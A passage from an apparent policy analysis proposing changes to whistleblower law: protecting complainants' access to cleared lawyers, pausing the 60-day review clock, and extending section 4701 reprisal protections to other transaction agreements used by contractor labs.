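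If the accused agency controlled the list of lawyers, it could delay access or remove a lawyer, weakening a complaint before anyone had examined it. Mark Zaid's case shows that a lawyer's own clearance can come under attack. The ICIG would be a better choice, although the president can dismiss that official too.

A smaller change, with almost no downside, would be for Congress to pause the 60-day clock for requesting an external review while a lawyer's request for access is pending. The agency would then gain nothing from delay, and no additional people would see classified material.

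### Adding other transactions to section 4701

Congress could close the gap that matters most for prototype work by adding a sentence to section 4701 stating that "contract" includes an other transaction agreement. This is also the easiest gap to close, but none of the three versions of the contractor bill closes it. They all refer only to contracts, subcontracts, grants and subgrants.

Companies could object that Congress created these agreements to spare them the cost of procurement law, and that each restored rule makes the agreements less attractive to firms new to government work. This is a good argument against rules that require a special accounting system, but a ban on reprisals costs much less. Companies would have to inform staff of their rights and sometimes answer a complaint, but most of the expense would fall on those that punish people for reporting wrongdoing. Labs that handle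 classified information under these agreements already have to follow the industrial security rules, which are far more demanding than such a ban.

Passing the contractor bill without such a sentence could make the problem slightly worse. A lab's lawyers could argue that Congress left other transactions out when it rewrote section 4701 in 2026, even though they were already a default way to buy software. Courts are usually wary of drawing conclusions from what Congress did not do, so the argument might fail, but an engineer on a prototype project would have to pay a lawyer to answer it.
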